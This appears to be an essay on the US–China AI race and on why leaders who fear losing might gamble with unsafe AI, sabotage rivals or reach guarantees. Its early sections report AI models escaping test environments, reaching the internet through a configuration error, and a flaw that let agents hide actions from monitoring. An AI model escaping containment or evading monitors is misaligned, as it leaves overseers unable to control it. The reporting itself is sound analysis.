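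No public evidence shows that Meta accepted dangers in 2026 that it had refused before Llama 4. Its AI systems have been involved in incidents during training, but *Anthropic-Aktie steigt* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX on finanzen.at, describes these as less serious than OpenAI's. The worst known escapes happened at OpenAI, which was near the front of the race, but this may be because more capable systems are better at escaping, not because OpenAI was more careless.

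### OpenAI and Anthropic slow down

OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found.

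Outside evaluators had found further weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its safeguards, but the evaluators told reporters they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called this a precaution, not a response to a particular incident, and said he would wait longer if the safety work wasn't good enough by January.

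These delays are short compared with the American lead over China. If the best Chinese model is six and a half months behind, six weeks is about a fifth of the gap and 11 days about 6 per cent. The delays matter more against other American companies, which may be only weeks away. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause came at "a real competitive cost", and complains that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals keep to comparable standards.

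Investors didn't obviously punish Anthropic for its caution. Its shares rose by as much as 7.8 per cent on the day of the announcement, though possibly for other reasons. The company could also afford to wait, because it had recently raised more than $100 billion by selling shares to the public.

These cases don't show that companies in front have more room to be careful than those behind. OpenAI stopped because its models had escaped, and Meta reports a longer delay than either of its rivals although it started from behind. Some insiders also think the front-runners are reckless. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving AI.

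Competition seems to affect how much caution the front-runners will accept. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. According to Playtech's *Sam Altman avertizează că AI-ul evoluează prea repede*, Amodei admitted that this was much shorter than the 60 days he had previously supported. He made that compromise while his company had the highest-scoring public model.

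## When falling behind in AI could cost a leader office or life

None of the leaders in the contests from Sputnik to 2026 seems to have expected prison or death for coming second. A leader could expect either if a rival's AI could disarm or overthrow his regime, if he had staked his authority on winning, or if the race became part of a war.

### A rival that could disarm the regime

Nuclear weapons protect governments as well as countries, because an enemy is unlikely to march on the capital of a country that can retaliate with them. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung describe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* how very capable AI might remove this protection. It might let a rival find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. The leader of the weaker country would then be in much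 the same position as a ruler losing a war to an invader.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes this possibility seriously, as do Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The political scientist James Fearon doubts it because he thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligent system devised them. Others expect spies to steal any advantage before it matters much.

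Arithmetic supports Fearon. Suppose a country has 400 warheads that can reach its enemy. If the enemy destroys 95 per cent of them on the ground and shoots down 90 per cent of the rest, two still arrive. Few governments would risk losing two cities to overthrow a foreign regime that was leaving them alone.

A leader who fears being disarmed also has better options than rushing untested AI. He can build more missiles, which is slow but well understood. The Pentagon's estimate of China's warheads rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. He could also let machines decide when to launch, which is more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues think this might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. A desperate leader might therefore take risks with his country's nuclear forces rather than in its AI laboratories.

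Even a disarmed leader wouldn't necessarily lose office. After Japan surrendered in 1945, the Americans hanged Hideki Tojo, who had been prime minister for most of the war, but let Emperor Hirohito keep his throne. A leader who expected Hirohito's treatment would have much less reason to gamble than one who expected Tojo's.

### A leader who promised victory

Trump has done more than most leaders to make himself culpable for a defeat in AI. In September 2026 he said the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Most outside estimates of the lead are about half that or less, so a strong Chinese model would embarrass him more than if he had said nothing.

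Blame makes leaders more likely to lose office without making the loss any worse for them. Democratic leaders responsible for a defeat usually return to private life, and a personalist ruler may survive one because nobody can remove him. The argument that leaders losing a war gamble to save themselves fits best where colleagues or officers can depose the leader and would then imprison him.

The argument could also apply to a democracy that prosecutes its former leaders. South Korean courts sent two former presidents, Lee Myung-bak and Park Geun-hye, to prison, and American prosecutors brought four criminal cases against Trump in 2023, after his first term. A president who expected to go to prison if his party lost the next election might fear anything that turned voters away, including a defeat in AI. He would be prosecuted for something unrelated to AI, so that defeat would matter only if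 it decided the election.

Xi has made fewer promises that he could clearly break. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which is broad enough that he could claim success through robots or cheap, widely used models. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Hardly anyone seems to predict that Xi's colleagues would overthrow him for having the second-best models.

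### A race that becomes part of a war

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

If China fought for Taiwan and began to lose, the war would expose its leader to the dangers that Goemans measured. AI would give him a possible way out. He might release cyberweapons without proper testing, or let autonomous weapons choose their targets, much as Germany's rulers turned to unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917. The argument about war applies here almost unchanged.

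Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act faster than its adversaries. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend. But he says there are still no concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war.

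A Chinese leader might instead start a war because he was losing the AI race, hoping to cut off America's supply of chips. This would be a poor way to catch up, because the United States already has far more AI computing power than China. America's existing chips would keep running even if Taiwan's factories were destroyed, and China would lose whatever Taiwanese-made chips it still buys, smuggles in or rents.

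Neither government currently talks as though it wants this war. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump repeated that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. A war over Taiwan still seems a more plausible route to a desperate gamble with AI than a disarming strike does, because the war requires only existing technology.

### Attacking the rival's project

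A leader who can't catch up might try to slow his rival down. Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (then head of Scale AI) build their strategy on this possibility.

A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has a reason to stop the project. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone may suffer. The threatened state could begin with spying, go on to covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and finally attack power supplies or bomb data centres. Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage, so stopping a project should be easier than matching it.

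If every great power expects this response, none should make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the superpowers' situation. To keep it stable, they suggest that governments build data centres far from cities and agree on how they would escalate.

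Whether sabotage tempts a leader depends on how secure he is, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose keeping office is worth 10 to him, and a punished exit or death is worth −10. If he is otherwise doomed, rushing has a 5 per cent chance of saving him. Sabotage has a 30 per cent chance of saving him and a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills him. Waiting is then worth −10, rushing −9 and sabotage −4. He prefers sabotage despite the risk of war because he expects to be ruined anyway. For a secure leader, waiting might be worth 9.4. If failed sabotage short of war left his position unchanged, sabotage would be worth only about 7.6, so he would refuse it.

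Critics doubt that sabotage would work or deter anyone. One example is Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's 2025 essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Nobody can say exactly which training run would justify an attack, so the trigger would be less clear than a nuclear launch. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and think a leader might take that risk again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

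Sabotage also tends only to delay a rival. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium. A country six months behind in AI would have to repeat such attacks for as long as its rival kept building.

This debate affects how large a lead the United States should want. Anthropic argues that a long American lead would be safer, because a close race would push companies to release models without careful testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. But if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, a lead long enough to promise dominance also gives the country behind its strongest reason to attack. Both could be right, because a long lead could let the leading country be more careful even as it frightens its rival.

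### Safer at home while behind abroad

AI may also make an autocrat safer, even if his country never has the best models. Autocrats have always depended on people to watch and repress their opponents, and those people can refuse or change sides. Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove that dependence, and cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. Anthropic makes this argument in support of stricter chip controls, which would help it against Chinese competitors.

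Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The systems they studied date from the 2010s and early 2020s, so a ruler can benefit from AI without a frontier model.

AI surveillance could easily lower a leader's risk of removal by more than a lag raises it. By Burke's estimates, a lag might raise an average leader's annual risk of irregular removal from 3.6 to about 4.4 per cent. Surveillance that cut this risk by a quarter would lower it to 3.3 per cent, less than before the lag. The quarter is only an illustration, because no study has measured how much AI reduces the risk of a coup.

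A surveillance system that prevents protests may not prevent coups, though, and the ruler may have to fear the people who run it. In 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence service shot the country's dictator, Park Chung-hee, at a private dinner. A ruler who replaces thousands of informers with one system becomes more dependent on whoever controls it. If a rival's better models could break into that system, falling behind in AI would endanger the ruler at home after all.

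### Why belief in catastrophe matters

A leader who expects to die if he loses the race has little personal reason to fear an AI catastrophe, because it would leave him no worse off than losing. A secure leader could lose everything in a catastrophe, so he should be cautious unless he thinks one is very unlikely.

To see how strong this effect is, consider a leader who cares only about his own survival and is certain to lose the race if he waits. Let q be the chance that losing kills him, w the chance that rushing wins the race, and d the chance that rushing causes a catastrophe that kills him. If he waits, he survives with probability 1 − q. If he rushes, he has to escape the catastrophe and then either win or survive losing, so his chance is (1 − d)(1 − q + qw). Rushing improves his odds if

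d < qw / (1 − q + qw)

The table shows the highest risk of catastrophe he would accept if rushing had a 30 per cent chance of winning.

| Chance that losing kills him | Highest risk of catastrophe he accepts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 100% | Anything short of certainty |

A leader's decision depends on how dangerous he believes rushing is, and his estimate may be far off. Suppose rushing has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A leader with a 50 per cent chance of being killed for losing would rush even if he knew this. A leader with only a 1 per cent chance of being killed would rush if he thought the risk of catastrophe was 0.1 per cent, but not if he knew the true figure. Promising leaders safety if they lose could restrain the first leader, but not the second, who needs better information about the danger of rushing.

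An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the present situation a "suicide region", in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but fear the other will get it first. It argues that racing is rational because both sides share the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize. But a person's risk of death is no smaller because others share it. The argument works only if losing the race is about as bad for the leader as extinction, and the article assumes that defeat would be "fatal" without giving evidence.

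The public record doesn't show that leaders hold such beliefs. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to start a preventive war but also less careful with their own systems. Trump called the technology "almost completely good" at the Shenzhen summit, then said in Washington that "it may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing China's state news agency, reports that Xi told him both countries should keep AI under human control. Neither man risked anything by saying this, so the remarks are weak evidence of what they privately expect. Age may matter too. Trump is 80 and Xi is 73, so a catastrophe 20 years away threatens them less than it threatens most of the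 people they govern.

Most leaders also care about their families and countries, but a doomed leader may stop caring. In March 1945, Adolf Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's factories, bridges and railways, and said that the nation had proved to be the weaker. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, obstructed the order. Speer expected to outlive the war, so he had a reason to want something left of the country.

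### What the loser could be promised

Safe exile stops a ruler from gambling by making defeat survivable. Krcmaric's evidence suggests that rulers cling to power when they lose that option. An equivalent for an AI race would have to make it safe to come second, but a country can't move out of its rival's reach as an exiled ruler can.

The rival could promise not to attack or overthrow the regime, but such promises have a mixed record. In 1962 Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles, and Fidel Castro ruled for more than four decades afterwards. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, but in 2011 NATO aircraft bombed his forces during a revolt, and rebels killed him. North Korea's government cited Libya that year as a reason to keep its own weapons.

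AI makes these promises harder to trust, because the side that makes them may grow stronger every year. That side can easily keep a pledge of restraint while it is six months ahead, but would be tempted to break it if its lead became decisive. Its pledge would be more credible if the laggard could still retaliate. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 helped preserve both superpowers' ability to retaliate by limiting the missile defences that might have let one disarm the other. It lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew.

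Sharing the benefits of AI would make losing less damaging, but only if the winner couldn't easily take them back. A country that expects a supplier to cut it off has good reason not to depend on that supplier. Washington agreed to sell H200 chips to China in December 2025 and tightened other chip rules less than a year later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s because they are building their own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

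The third possibility is a limit on both sides that each can verify. A laggard that could see its rival holding back would have less need to rush or to sabotage the rival's work. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Inspectors could count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but they would struggle to detect a better training method. A limit on hardware therefore seems more practical than one on capability, although AI might eventually help monitor an agreement.

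The value of a promise also depends on who makes it. An American president can offer restraint for the rest of his term, but a treaty that binds his successors needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. And no foreign government can protect a leader from his domestic rivals, who carry out most irregular removals. American guarantees would help Xi only if he feared the United States. If he feared that his party would jail him for losing the race, only the party could reassure him, perhaps by treating retired leaders well.

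### The US-China talks

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to continue it. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

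The channel could reduce the danger from sabotage. If a Chinese data centre failed during a tense week, or an American company's agents escaped and broke into Chinese systems, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating an accident as an attack. But the Greek outlet InfoCom reported that the White House gave no starting date for the channel, and that the two sides hadn't said which incidents it would cover or what they would tell each other.

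Trump publicly opposed sharing more. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," CBS News quoted him as saying. But in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. If both armies respected the agreement, it would rule out the desperate option of handing launch decisions to machines. But VOA reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti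 nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese account mentions human control of AI in general but no specific military limits. The article also notes that Xi and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands.

Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a real change from his position in September, but he gave no details or timetable. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account includes promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations.

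So far the talks have produced ways to avoid misunderstandings but no guarantees for whoever loses. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent still wants American laboratories to keep their lead. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see those rules and the changing politics in Washington as tests of the détente. The understanding also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump, who has about two years left in office, told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the agreement on military AI in writing and define the guardrails.
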